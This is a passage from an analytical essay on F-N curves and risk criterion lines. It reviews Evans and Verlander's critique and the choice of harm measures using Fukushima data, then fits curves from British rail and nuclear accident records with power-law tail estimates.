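Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, reject criterion lines of any slope, arguing that they are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, reproduces the argument.

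A plant passes if its curve is nowhere above the line. This is the same as calculating the ratio F(N)/C(N) at every number of deaths and taking the largest:

v = max F(N)/C(N).

The plant passes if v is 1 or less. If v is 3, the regulator would have to raise the whole line by a factor of 3 for the plant to just pass. A planner who picks the design with the lowest v is using what decision theorists call a minimax rule, because it minimises the maximum.

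Evans and Verlander's first objection is that the rule depends on nothing about the plant except this ratio. If the line is 0.01/N, the limit at 1,000 deaths is 0.00001 a year. A plant whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people and has a frequency of 0.000011 a year therefore has a v of 1.1 and fails, with expected fatalities of 0.011 a year. The plant that lies exactly on the line passes, although its expected fatalities are 0.075 a year, nearly seven times as many.

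Aversion to large accidents would justify this result only if it were extreme. The plant that passes also has accidents with 1,000 deaths, only 10% less often than the plant that fails, and it has accidents with 10 or more deaths about 90 times as often. If we square the number of deaths in each accident before averaging, the plant that passes still scores worse, at 20 against 11. The order reverses only if we raise the number of deaths to about the eleventh power, which would make an accident with 20 deaths roughly 2,000 times as bad as one with 10.

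The second objection, which Evans and Verlander consider more serious, is that the rule gives different answers when someone describes the same risks differently. If two systems are each just tolerable, they should still be just tolerable when a regulator considers them together. Evans and Verlander use the line 1/N and two systems:

- System 1 has an accident with 10 deaths 0.1 times a year, so v = 0.1 × 10 = 1.
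- System 2 has an accident with 100 deaths 0.01 times a year, so v = 0.01 × 100 = 1.

The limit for the two systems together should be the sum of their separate limits, which is 2/N. The combined frequency of 10 or more deaths is 0.11 a year against a limit of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55. At 100 deaths, the frequency is 0.01 and the limit is 0.02, a ratio of 0.5. So v is 0.55 for the combination, when it should be 1. It is too low because each system reaches its limit at a value of N where the other is below its own.

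The effect is large enough to change decisions. If both systems had accidents 1.5 times as often, each would fail on its own with a v of 1.5, but the two together would pass with a v of 0.825. Jongejan notes that Evans and Verlander showed that redistributing activities between two airlines could change whether the risk was tolerable. Such a redistribution need not change the number of people killed.

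A regulator could apply the same 1/N limit to the combination instead of adding the two parts' limits. The combination would then fail with a v of 1.1, although both parts passed, and the owner would have a reason to split the business in two.

In a version of the example with a single choice, a government tosses a coin to decide which of the two systems to build. Before the toss, the frequency of 10 or more deaths is 0.055 a year, the average for the two systems, so v is again 0.55. Under the rule, the two systems are equally bad, but a coin toss between them is far better than either. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. According to the axiom, someone who considers two options equally good should consider a coin toss between them just as good.

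Abrahamsen and Aven (2008), in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*, reached a similar conclusion about risk acceptance criteria in general. They found that the criteria can violate both the independence axiom and a weaker version of it in rank-dependent utility theory, which allows extra weight on the worst outcomes. A regulator therefore can't fully defend the criteria by saying that people care more about the worst case.

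Jongejan shows that a criterion line can contradict the judgment of the person who drew it. Suppose she finds a plant just acceptable when it has accidents with 10 deaths 0.01 times a year and accidents with 100 deaths 0.0001 times a year. She draws her line through the plant's curve, so the limit for accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.0101 a year. Engineers then find a way to eliminate the larger accident. If she counts every death equally, she should now accept accidents with 10 deaths up to 0.011 times a year, or up to 0.02 if she weights each accident by the square of its deaths. The line still allows only 0.0101, which would be right only if she thought 100 deaths no worse than 10.

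### Minimising expected harm

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule of minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. The regulator decides how bad an accident of each size is, multiplies that by its frequency and adds up the products. If every death counts equally, the two systems score 1 each and 2 together. If the regulator squares the number of deaths in each accident, they score 10 and 100, or 110 together. Scores add up under any weighting, so merging or splitting systems makes no difference as long as the limits are also added and the analyst doesn't split one accident into several. Britain's risk integral is a rule of this kind.

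This rule is coherent, but it needs an agreed measure of how bad each accident is, and people disagree about that. Jongejan adds that accidents with 5 and 10 deaths may differ in more than the number of deaths, and that a decision-maker's view of an accident with 10 deaths may depend on how many smaller accidents have happened. If it does, multiplying each size by a fixed weight no longer represents what the decision-maker wants. The rule also produces a single number, so readers can't see the shape of the curve unless the regulator publishes both.

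### Can the line be defended?

The most common defence of a criterion line is that regulators use it only as a screen, to decide where to look more closely. Jongejan thinks F-N lines can be a practical way to roughly balance risks against other interests, although he doubts that anyone can derive them from expected utility theory. Spouge and Skjong recommend treating the lines for passenger ships as guidelines. A ship above the line may offer an opportunity to reduce risk, but its risk is not necessarily unacceptable.

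This largely answers the objection about coherence, because a plant above the line only gets further study. It answers the first objection less well. A screen using the line 0.01/N would send the plant with 0.011 expected deaths for further study but pass the one with 0.075. The defence works only if plants below the line also receive some scrutiny, as they do in Britain, where owners must keep reducing risks that are already tolerable.

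The line does not directly protect against bad estimates, though this is another defence offered for it. If analysts put the frequency of the worst accident ten times too low, the point on the F-N curve is also ten times too low, and the plant may pass when it should fail. An overestimate can also affect the result more under the line, because one point wrongly placed above it is enough to fail a plant.

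But the line does limit how far a plant can offset the risk of large accidents by reducing small ones. If the only limit were 0.075 expected deaths a year, a plant that eliminated its small accidents could have an accident with 1,000 deaths at a frequency of 0.000075 a year, which is 7.5 times what the line allows. Engineers have good records of small accidents and almost none of large ones, so a regulator may reasonably refuse to let a reduction in small accidents offset a risk of large ones that is a guess. This justifies a separate limit on large accidents, but it doesn't justify any particular slope.

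The third defence is to use the line as a constraint alongside cost-benefit analysis. The regulator first rules out plants that could cause disasters too often, then weighs costs and benefits for the rest. A constraint doesn't have to rank the plants that pass, so the first objection doesn't defeat this defence, but the constraint still has to give the same answer when a company merges or splits.

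Vrijling's Dutch criterion, which limits the average number of deaths plus three standard deviations, comes closer to doing this. It uses the whole distribution instead of the worst ratio. Evans and Verlander's two systems score 10.5 and 31 separately, a total of 41.5, but 33.5 together, because the standard deviations of independent risks do not simply add. The combined score is therefore 19% less than the sum, compared with 45% less under the criterion line.

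Vrijling avoids most of the remaining trouble by applying the criterion to a whole activity in a whole country, so there is nothing to merge. The problem returns when the government divides the national limit among sites. Jongejan proposes dividing it by the amount of hazardous material each site handles, adjusted for how dangerous the material is. In his example, the national line for road transport is 1.5/N² and the busiest of six imaginary routes carries 36% of the adjusted quantity, so its line is 0.54/N². If every route stays below its own line, the national curve must stay below the national line. A route can still exceed its line when the national curve is below the national line, but that kind of error leads to unnecessary spending rather than more deaths.

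He also shows a problem that arises if a government applies the same line to every kilometre. Suppose one 25-kilometre route is exactly at the limit throughout, while another is at five times the limit for one kilometre and a tenth of it for the other 24. The second route fails, although its total frequency is less than a third of the first one's. A limit on expected deaths per kilometre would fail it too, so the problem comes from judging each kilometre separately, not from the F-N line.

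Norway's petroleum regulations have required operators to set their own risk acceptance criteria for major accidents. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, use expected utility theory to examine this practice and conclude that the authorities should set any such criteria. An operator doesn't bear all the harm from an accident, so the limit that suits it will usually be looser than the one that suits its neighbours.

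## Which consequence should the curve measure?

The horizontal axis can measure harms other than deaths, although people who argue about the slope of a criterion line usually assume that it measures deaths. The choice of harm can determine whether an accident appears on the graph.

A reactor accident does harm in a chain of steps. The plant releases radioactive material, the wind carries it to people, and the radiation may kill some of them soon afterwards and others decades later. The government also moves people away and closes the land, which costs money. An analyst can stop at any of these steps and plot the result.

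| Measure | What it captures | What the analyst needs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material released | How well the plant contains an accident | Models of the reactor and its containment | Whether anybody lives nearby |
| Dose at the site boundary | Danger to one person close to the plant | Also the weather and how long the person stays | How many people receive a dose |
| Early deaths | Immediate loss of life | Also where people live and how fast they leave | Cancer, displacement and lost land |
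| Later cancer deaths | Delayed loss of life | Also small doses to millions of people, and a dose model | Harm done by the evacuation |
| People displaced | Disruption of people's lives | A forecast of evacuation orders and of public fear | How long people stay away |
| Land lost | Lasting damage to a place | A dose limit for living there, and a clean-up plan | What people used the land for |
| Money | Many kinds of harm in one unit | Also prices, compensation rules and court rulings | Who bears the loss |

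The measures near the top are easier to verify. Engineers can test a filter before the plant opens, and after the Windscale fire, investigators could estimate the release from iodine on the ground. Each later step usually needs another model. If four steps are each uncertain by a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 4.

But the early measures give less information about harm. Farmer's horizontal axis measures the release of iodine-131, which has a half-life of about eight days, so hardly any remains after three months. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and can keep land closed for decades. Two accidents that release the same amount of iodine sit at the same place on Farmer's axis, even if one also releases enough caesium to force everyone out of a district.

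### The harm at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-east Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Reconstruction Agency (2026) counts 19,782 deaths and 2,550 missing people from the whole disaster. The earthquake and tsunami killed most of them, so the nuclear accident's toll must be counted separately.

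Radiation caused no early deaths at Fukushima. Ashley, Vaughan and colleagues reported no radiation deaths of any kind in their 2017 review of emergency planning, *Considerations in relation to off-site emergency procedures and response for nuclear accidents*. Japan's labour ministry later accepted, in 2018 and for compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer.

The evacuation killed far more people. The agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026) lists 2,350 "disaster-related deaths" in Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2025. This category covers deaths from injuries that got worse and from illnesses brought on by the physical strain of life as an evacuee. Of those who died, 2,112 were aged 66 or over.

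Some of them had fled the tsunami rather than the reactors. The six municipalities that the government evacuated completely account for 1,277 of the deaths. Adding five that it partly evacuated brings the total to 2,092, but 522 of those deaths are from the city of Minamisoma, which the tsunami also struck. The true figure for the nuclear evacuation is probably between 1,277 and 2,092.

The timing of the deaths also suggests that the nuclear evacuation contributed to them. In Fukushima, 40% of them came more than a year after the earthquake. In Iwate and Miyagi, prefectures that the tsunami devastated but that had no nuclear evacuation zone, the share was 4%. Long displacement would explain the difference, although local officials may have differed in how readily they attributed late deaths to the disaster.

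About 160,000 people were living as evacuees in May 2012, according to Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees*, and 22,625 still were in May 2026. Both figures include people who left without an order, some because they feared radiation. A count of evacuees would treat someone who left for a week the same as someone who has been away for 14 years. Measuring person-years away from home would account for the difference. For example, 100,000 people away for a week make about 1,900 person-years, and 1,000 people away for 14 years make 14,000.

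In April 2011, the evacuation zones covered about 12% of the prefecture, according to Fukushima Prefecture's *The Specified Reconstruction and Revitalization Base Areas*. That is roughly 1,650 square kilometres, based on the total area of 13,783 square kilometres given in the prefecture's *Transition of evacuation designated zones*. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that about 309 square kilometres remained closed to habitation by December 2025.

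These areas depend on government policy as well as on the release. Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the evacuation zones* describes how officials widened the evacuation radius from 2 to 20 kilometres in less than a day. In April they added places outside that circle where the dose might reach 20 millisieverts in a year. Japan chose the strictest value in the range of 20 to 100 given by international guidance for emergencies. A government that chose 100 would have recorded less lost land and fewer displaced people after the same release, but the people who stayed would have received higher doses.

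The economy ministry's cost estimate rose from ¥11 trillion in 2013 to ¥21.5 trillion ($188 billion) in 2016, Asia Times reported. By March 2026 the official estimate was ¥23.4 trillion for decommissioning, decontamination and compensation, according to The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). It could rise again, because the full-scale removal of melted fuel has not begun.

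Part of the bill comes from decisions that engineers could not have predicted. 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026), a news report on the findings of Japan's Board of Audit, gives two examples. After court rulings, a government panel widened compensation for mental distress in 2022, which added an estimated ¥385 billion for 1.48 million people. The plant's owner has also paid about ¥90 billion for losses that followed its release of treated water into the sea, including those from other countries' import restrictions.

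Still, the total has only about doubled in 13 years. On a logarithmic axis, doubling moves the accident about a third of the way from one power of ten to the next, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty in most accident frequencies.

### One accident on two curves

A hypothetical country has had three major accidents in 100 years: one like Fukushima, a gas explosion and a train crash. The figures for the last two are invented. The frequency for each accident is the number of accidents in the record that were at least as large, divided by 100 years.

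| Accident | Early deaths | Frequency of at least this many deaths | Cost (¥ trillion) | Frequency of at least this cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas explosion | 500 | 0.01 a year | 0.2 | 0.02 a year |
| Train crash | 30 | 0.02 a year | 0.02 | 0.03 a year |
| Fukushima | 0 | Not on the curve | 23.4 | 0.01 a year |

Fukushima caused no early deaths, and a logarithmic axis has no zero, so the accident can't be plotted on the F-N curve for early deaths. The country's curve would be the same if the accident had never happened. On the cost curve, Fukushima is the largest of the three accidents and accounts for 99% of the average yearly cost.

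The F-N curve changes if the analyst includes deaths from the evacuation. With either 1,277 or 2,092 deaths, Fukushima becomes the deadliest accident in the table, and the frequency of accidents with 500 or more deaths doubles. Either figure also exceeds the 100 to 1,000 eventual deaths that HSE took as the nuclear equivalent of a Canvey accident, though HSE was thinking mostly of cancer deaths.

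Leaving out these deaths can also lead to bad emergency plans. If an analyst counts only deaths from radiation, a wider evacuation nearly always seems better, because it lowers the dose and the deaths it causes aren't counted. British planners try to avoid this. Ashley and colleagues explain that Britain sets a lower and an upper level for each emergency measure, based on the dose it would prevent. Below the lower level, planners don't recommend the measure, because its ordinary risks and disruption would probably outweigh the benefit. Above the upper level, they always recommend it.

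### Counting cancers that nobody can observe

WASH-1400 left later cancers off its comparison curves. A curve that includes them has to rely on calculated deaths, because a small dose raises a person's risk of cancer by too little for doctors to detect. Analysts multiply the collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses in person-sieverts, by a risk per sievert. They usually assume that risk is proportional to dose down to zero, which is called the linear no-threshold model. Under this model, one sievert shared among a million people causes as many expected deaths as one sievert shared among a thousand.

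The next table applies this model to an imaginary accident, assuming a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, which is close to the value radiation protection specialists commonly use.

| Group | People | Dose to each (millisieverts) | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Calculated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the plant | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Rest of the region | 1,000,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 250 |
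| Rest of the continent | 100,000,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 500 |

The total is 800 deaths, but it would be 300 if the analyst counted only deaths within the region, or 50 if doses below 10 millisieverts turned out to be harmless. The number of deaths plotted on the F-N diagram therefore varies by a factor of 16 for the same accident at the same frequency. The British criterion, extended at a slope of -1, would allow this accident once in 5,000 years if it killed 50 people, but only once in 80,000 years if it killed 800.

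Observation can't settle which total is right. If a fifth of the people on the continent die of cancer anyway, that is 20 million deaths, and an extra 500 would be undetectable. Most of the total comes from multiplying a tiny, unproven added risk, 5 in a million for each distant person, by a very large population. That is a fair reason to distrust the 500, but not to replace it with zero, as a regional cut-off does, because the model used for people inside the region applies equally to those outside. The analyst also has to choose a cut-off in time, since contaminated ground can expose people for decades.

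The best solution is to publish the deaths separately for each range of doses, as in the table. A reader who doubts the model at low doses can then ignore the last row and still use the first.

Even when the number of deaths is agreed, an F-N curve leaves out how much life each person lost, so a death at 85 counts the same as a death at 5. *Changes in long-term life expectancy and years of life lost* (2025) estimates years of life lost in Fukushima Prefecture from records of 276,314 deaths from all causes between 2006 and 2018. This measure would give a smaller toll for an evacuation whose victims were mostly old, relative to an accident that killed children. Anyone who prefers it has to accept that saving a young person counts for more than saving an old one.

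### Ways of combining the harms

An analyst can convert every consequence into equivalent deaths. If being displaced counts as a thousandth of a death, Fukushima's 160,000 evacuees add 160 equivalent deaths, and if it counts as a hundredth, they add 1,600. The weight is a judgment about how bad it is to lose a home, which no measurement can supply, and it may depend on whether the loss lasts a month or a lifetime.

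Converting everything into money has a similar problem, because the analyst has to put a price on each death. At ¥500 million per death, the upper estimate of 2,092 evacuation deaths adds about ¥1 trillion to Fukushima's cost of ¥23.4 trillion. A reader who saw only the total would hardly notice the deaths. The analyst must also avoid counting losses twice, since some compensation already covers the harm of displacement. A plain sum also gives a yen lost by a poor family the same weight as a yen lost by a power company.

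A regulator could avoid these conversions by using separate curves for deaths, displacement and cost. But if each curve has its own limit, the limits together still imply a judgement about how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another. Separate curves also don't show which harms occur together. Suppose one plant has a single type of accident, which kills 100 people and costs ¥1 trillion. Another plant has two types, each as frequent as the first plant's accident. One kills 100 people but costs nothing, and the other costs ¥1 trillion but kills no one. The two plants have identical curves for deaths and for cost.

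National risk registers, in which governments compare threats such as floods and epidemics, often use severity scales. Britain's, for example, rates the impact of each risk from 1 to 5. Such a scale is practical when estimates are rough, but governments have to decide which amounts of different harms belong at the same level. If 1,000 deaths and £10 billion of damage are both level 5, the register rates them as equally severe.

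Combining the levels into one score takes another judgement. Suppose an accident like Fukushima scores 1 for early deaths, 5 for displacement and 5 for cost. The average is 3.7 and the maximum is 5. An epidemic that scores 5 for deaths, 1 for displacement and 5 for cost has the same average and maximum. The average lets a low score for one harm offset a high score for another, while the maximum ignores every harm except the worst. The top level also has no upper limit, so 1,000 deaths and 100,000 deaths can get the same score.

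### The Dutch case for a risk profile

In 1991 the president of the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, asked a committee to review the national policy on environmental risk, including its steep line for group risk. In *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), the committee argued that risk includes the nature of the damage as well as its probability and size. It wanted analysts to describe each risk by a profile of several attributes, which could include lost life expectancy, nuisance, reduced biodiversity and even how well a plant trains its operators.

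The committee also warned that analysts often neglect indirect effects, such as economic damage and lost jobs after a serious accident, even though these can be the most important part of the risk. Fukushima, 15 years later, fits this warning because land contamination, which the NRC left out of its safety goals, was a large part of the harm.

The committee thought that analysts should consult the authority responsible for the decision when choosing the attributes, because the choice depends on what people want to protect. It thought this authority should represent the preferences of everyone involved. The committee accepted strict numerical standards for routine problems, but saw less use for them where a risk lasts a long time, covers a large area, is poorly understood or comes from an activity of great importance to society.

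This is a good account of what a single number leaves out, but a regulator can't tell from a profile when a plant is safe enough. An authority can also emphasise whichever attribute favours the decision it already prefers. Fixing the attributes before the analysis starts would make that harder. But the committee wanted people to be free to study other measures as they learned more. Fukushima is a reason to allow this, since a list drawn up in advance might well have omitted deaths from the evacuation.

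For reactors, a reasonable compromise is to keep dose for designing the plant, where engineers need something they can check, and to judge the risk to society with two curves. One would count every death from the accident and the response to it, with calculated cancer deaths shown separately. The other would count person-years of displacement. Displacement depends on evacuation policy, but it is easier to verify afterwards than cancer deaths and does not have to be converted into money.

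## Can the curve be drawn from records of past disasters?

If a hazard has already caused many accidents, an analyst can draw an F-N curve without a risk assessment. The analyst lists the accidents over some period, counts those with N or more deaths and divides by the number of years. This works well for British train accidents but less well for nuclear accidents, wars and epidemics, where a few very large events cause most of the harm and the record contains too few of them to estimate their frequency reliably.

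### Fatal train accidents in Britain

Andrew Evans, who with Verlander wrote the 1997 critique of criterion lines, has tracked British train accidents for many years. His *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (2020) lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns between 1967 and 2019, which killed 321 people. The table shows the F-N curve calculated from his counts.

| Deaths (N) | Accidents with N or more deaths | Average frequency per year, 1967–2019 | Estimated frequency per year in 2019 |
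|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.53 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.83 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.34 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.094 | 0.011 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.057 | 0.0064 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.0021 |

The third column is the plain empirical curve, but it is out of date because the railway became much safer. There were 25 fatal accidents from 1967 to 1971 and one from 2007 to 2019. To correct for this, Evans divides the accidents in each period by the distance that trains ran and fits a trend that falls by a constant percentage each year. The best-fitting trend falls by 7.4% a year, with a standard error of 0.9%, and gives 0.289 accidents per billion train-kilometres for 2019. Trains ran 0.603 billion kilometres that year, so the estimate for 2019 is 0.174 accidents.

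He then multiplies 0.174 by 3.96, the average number of deaths per accident over the whole period, to get 0.69 deaths a year. The last column of the table shows the curve with the same correction, calculated by multiplying 0.174 by the share of accidents that killed N or more people. Without the correction, the average would be 6.1 deaths a year, almost nine times as high.

This assumes that accidents have become rarer but no less deadly. Evans found no significant trend in the number of deaths per accident, but with so few recent accidents he could easily have missed a trend. The five accidents since the start of 1997 killed 50 people, an average of 10 each. Using that average would raise the estimate for 2019 from 0.69 deaths to 1.7, although 31 of the 50 deaths were in one accident, at Ladbroke Grove. But the fitted trend implies about three fatal accidents between 2008 and 2019, and there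 were none. If the trend were right, the chance of that would be about 5%, so the true frequency may be lower than 0.174.

Even a rough curve can show what a safety measure would do. The Health and Safety Executive's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* compares rail accidents with road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001, and identifies the rail accidents that Automatic Train Protection could have prevented. This equipment stops a train that passes a red signal or goes too fast. On the later list, it would have prevented 32 of the 81 accidents, but only one of the five with 10 or more deaths.

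Collisions between trains and road vehicles have a very different curve. Over the same 53 years, 196 of these collisions were fatal, with 273 deaths. Their curve is more than twice as high as the one for other train accidents at one death (3.7 a year against 1.5), but less than half as high at 10 deaths (0.038 against 0.094).

The method is most reliable where accidents are common and the system changes slowly, but these accidents have the least need for an F-N curve. For ordinary road accidents, a few recent years provide plenty of data. For trains, Evans, in *Estimating transport fatality risk from past accident data*, prefers to fit a long-term trend. Severe industrial accidents are much rarer. According to Niehaus, in *Prospects for use of probabilistic safety criteria*, everyday accidents in the United States killed about 58 people in every 100,000 in 1973, while the expected toll from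 severe accidents at large technical installations was 0.22.

### Extending the curve

No accident on Evans's list killed more than 49 people, so the empirical curve drops to zero at 50. That can't be right, since a crowded train could obviously kill more. To go further, analysts often assume that large accidents follow a power law,

F(x) ∝ x^−α,

which, like a criterion line, is straight with slope −α on logarithmic axes. Here the tail exponent α describes how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger, not how much rarer a regulator wants them to be.

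Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, explain how to estimate it. The analyst chooses a threshold x_min, above which the power law is supposed to hold, and takes the n events at or above it. The estimate is

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min),

with a standard error of about α/√n. (Their own exponent is larger by 1 because it describes a density instead of a cumulative curve.) For whole numbers such as deaths, they recommend using x_min − ½ in place of x_min.

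If an analyst has 25 events and finds α = 1, the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2, so the 95% range is roughly 0.6 to 1.4. Extending the line to events 100 times larger than the threshold gives a central estimate that one event in 100 is that large. With α = 0.6 it is one in 16, and with α = 1.4 it is one in 630. The frequency is therefore uncertain by a factor of about six in each direction, even if the power law is exactly right.

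For British trains, 18 accidents killed five or more people, and the formula gives α = 1.5 with a standard error of 0.35. Extending the 2019 curve with this α gives an accident with 100 or more deaths about once in 2,600 years. Lowering or raising α by one standard error changes this to once in 900 years or once in 7,700. The estimate also depends on the threshold, and neither five deaths nor three is obviously the better choice. A threshold of three includes 27 accidents and lowers α to 1.05, which gives an accident with 100 or more deaths about once in 800 years.

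Fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, a common shortcut, can give a badly wrong exponent. Clauset and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial values from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. The fitted line gave an estimate of 0.39, while the formula above gave 1.50.

The formula always returns an exponent, even if the data don't follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend testing the fit and then comparing it with alternatives such as a lognormal distribution, which can look nearly straight over a limited range but eventually falls faster. They examined 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow a power law, and found that only some were consistent with one.

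### Averages that depend on the worst case

The value of α determines whether the average is meaningful. If α = 1.5, each tenfold band of severity adds less to the average than the band below it, and if α = 1, it adds the same amount, as with the two versions of Farmer's line. If α = 0.6, events ten times larger are only four times rarer, so each band adds 2.5 times as much as the one below.

When α is 1 or less, the average is therefore infinite unless something limits the size of the largest event. Expected fatalities, the area under the F-N curve, then depend mainly on where the analyst ends the curve. If α is below 1 and the maximum M is far above the threshold, the average is roughly proportional to M^(1−α). At α = 0.6, raising M a hundredfold multiplies the average by 100^0.4, or about six.

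Deaths from epidemics and wars do have a limit, which is the number of people alive. If epidemic deaths had a tail exponent of 0.6, the average would still be about six times higher with a maximum of 8 billion deaths than with a maximum of 80 million. Analysts can't determine which maximum to use from records of past epidemics, because an epidemic that killed everyone would have left no survivors to record it.

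An average calculated from past events is also misleading, because most short records don't contain a very large event. Their average is too low until one happens, and then it jumps. The F-N curve is better in this respect because its left side hardly changes after a disaster, although its right side is still a guess.

### Nuclear accidents

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) is the most detailed attempt to apply these methods to nuclear power. It compares the costs of 99 events, each of which killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage, with the curve calculated in WASH-1400. The calculated curve falls steeply at high costs, but the recorded costs follow a power law with α of about 0.7. Events costing more than $1 billion were about 100 times more frequent than the calculated curve implied.

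Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, expanded the list to 174 events. They measured each by its total cost, including clean-up, lost production, fines and $6 million for each death. Events costing $20 million or more had become less common since the 1970s, especially after Chernobyl, and were occurring about once a year across 388 reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of these events fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became heavier, with α at about 0.55. That estimate stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for any threshold from $20 million to $1 billion, which suggests it is reliable.

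In the published version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, depending on the model, or one every 87 to 216 years on average. The 2015 version gave 50 years for the same 50% chance.

These ranges leave out much of the uncertainty. The estimate of 0.55 comes from 59 events since 1980, so its standard error is about 0.07. Fukushima cost $166 billion on their figures, nearly four orders of magnitude above the threshold. At 0.003 events per reactor-year, the power law predicts one such accident about every 120 years, but varying the 0.55 estimate by two standard errors either way gives a range of 35 to 450 years.

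The average cost is even less certain, because α is below 1. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the 2015 model gives an average of $1.4 billion per event, or about the same per year. The average rises to $4 billion if the maximum is ten times higher, and to $11 billion if it is a hundred times higher. Wheatley and colleagues point out that New York and Zurich are both fairly close to nuclear plants, and that losing either city could cost tens of trillions of dollars. Insurers avoid the problem by capping what they will pay, which leaves governments to cover losses above the cap.

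The most pessimistic conclusions of Wheatley and colleagues also depend on their choice of a power law. When they fitted all the years together, a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite average, matched the data clearly better than a single power law. With the same rate of events, the lognormal would make a Fukushima-sized cost about four times rarer, occurring roughly once in 500 years. They reasonably preferred the power law because they thought the distribution had changed around 1980, and the power law fits the later years well.

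They also claim that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", events too large to fit even the heavy-tailed distribution of smaller accidents. An accident might become a dragon king if it runs out of control after passing a certain point. Their best evidence is the amount of radioactivity released. On a logarithmic scale, the four largest releases (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, a 1957 accident in the Soviet Union) are all between 7 and 8, with a gap between them and the smaller releases. A model that treats these four as a separate group fits significantly better (p = 0.04).

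I find this less convincing because of Three Mile Island, whose release scores 7.9, higher than Fukushima's 7.5. Yet Sornette left it out of his 2012 count of large releases because little radioactive gas and iodine escaped. The evidence from costs is also weaker, with p-values around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also classes the largest nuclear accidents as dragon kings, but notes that the shape of the data weakens the tests on the 20 largest events.

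Specialists in risk assessment have objected to such comparisons between records and calculations. According to Wheatley and colleagues, they say most assessments cover only normal operation or failures inside the plant, so nobody should expect the results to match a worldwide record of everything that went wrong. Others argue that each reactor is unique and that the industry fixes problems after each accident, so past accidents happened at plants that no longer exist in the same form. Windscale, for example, led to multiple barriers against releases, and Three Mile Island led to better simulators for training operators.

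Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers also cover people and companies that learn from their mistakes, and still find stable patterns in the losses. But insurers usually have thousands of claims, and they can raise prices the next year if their estimates are wrong. Wheatley and colleagues also found two large changes themselves, in severity after Three Mile Island and in frequency after Chernobyl. It is too early to say whether Fukushima led to a third.

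It is also unclear whether the industry learns as steadily as its defenders suggest. Rose and Sweeting (2016) used past accidents to estimate a rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. They found little or no effect of learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. They relied on lists by a newspaper and by Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't publish one.

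### How a list can mislead

When small events are missing from the record, the tail looks heavier than it is. Suppose 200 accidents have cost $1 million or more, and 10 of those cost $10 million or more. The larger accidents are 20 times rarer, so α is about 1.3 and the average cost is finite. If newspapers had not reported 120 of the smaller accidents, a list compiled from them would contain only 80 accidents, including the same 10 large ones. α would then appear to be about 0.9, which implies an infinite average.

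This is a concern for nuclear power. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) report in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* that French operators alone record about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, and that few if any of these reach the international database. The paper's $20 million threshold helps, because a costly accident is harder to miss. Reporting may also have improved after Three Mile Island, which would explain part of the fall in the median cost.

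The analyst also has to choose what to divide the number of events by. Wheatley and colleagues include events at uranium mills, fuel factories and waste stores, but divide by the number of reactors. Five of the 15 costliest events on their 2015 list happened at Sellafield, a British site with a large fuel reprocessing business. These events belong in an estimate of the total cost of nuclear power, but not in an assessment of whether a new reactor is safe.

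Exposure also changes over time. Wheatley and colleagues mention that wars, terrorism and epidemics have plentiful historical data, but old and new events may not be comparable. About 600 million people were alive in 1700, so an epidemic that killed 1% of them caused 6 million deaths. The same share today would be 80 million. If the analyst scales old events up to today's population, the right side of the curve rises. This scaling makes sense if diseases spread as they did in 1700, but modern medicine has slowed their spread and air travel has sped it up.

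Most of these methods also treat events as independent. Sornette and colleagues show that the world has had three core-damage accidents if the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one, or five if they count separately. Over 15,000 reactor-years, this gives a rate of one accident per 5,000 or per 3,000 reactor-years. Wars are even harder to count, since a historian could call the Second World War one war or several, and each choice gives a different curve.

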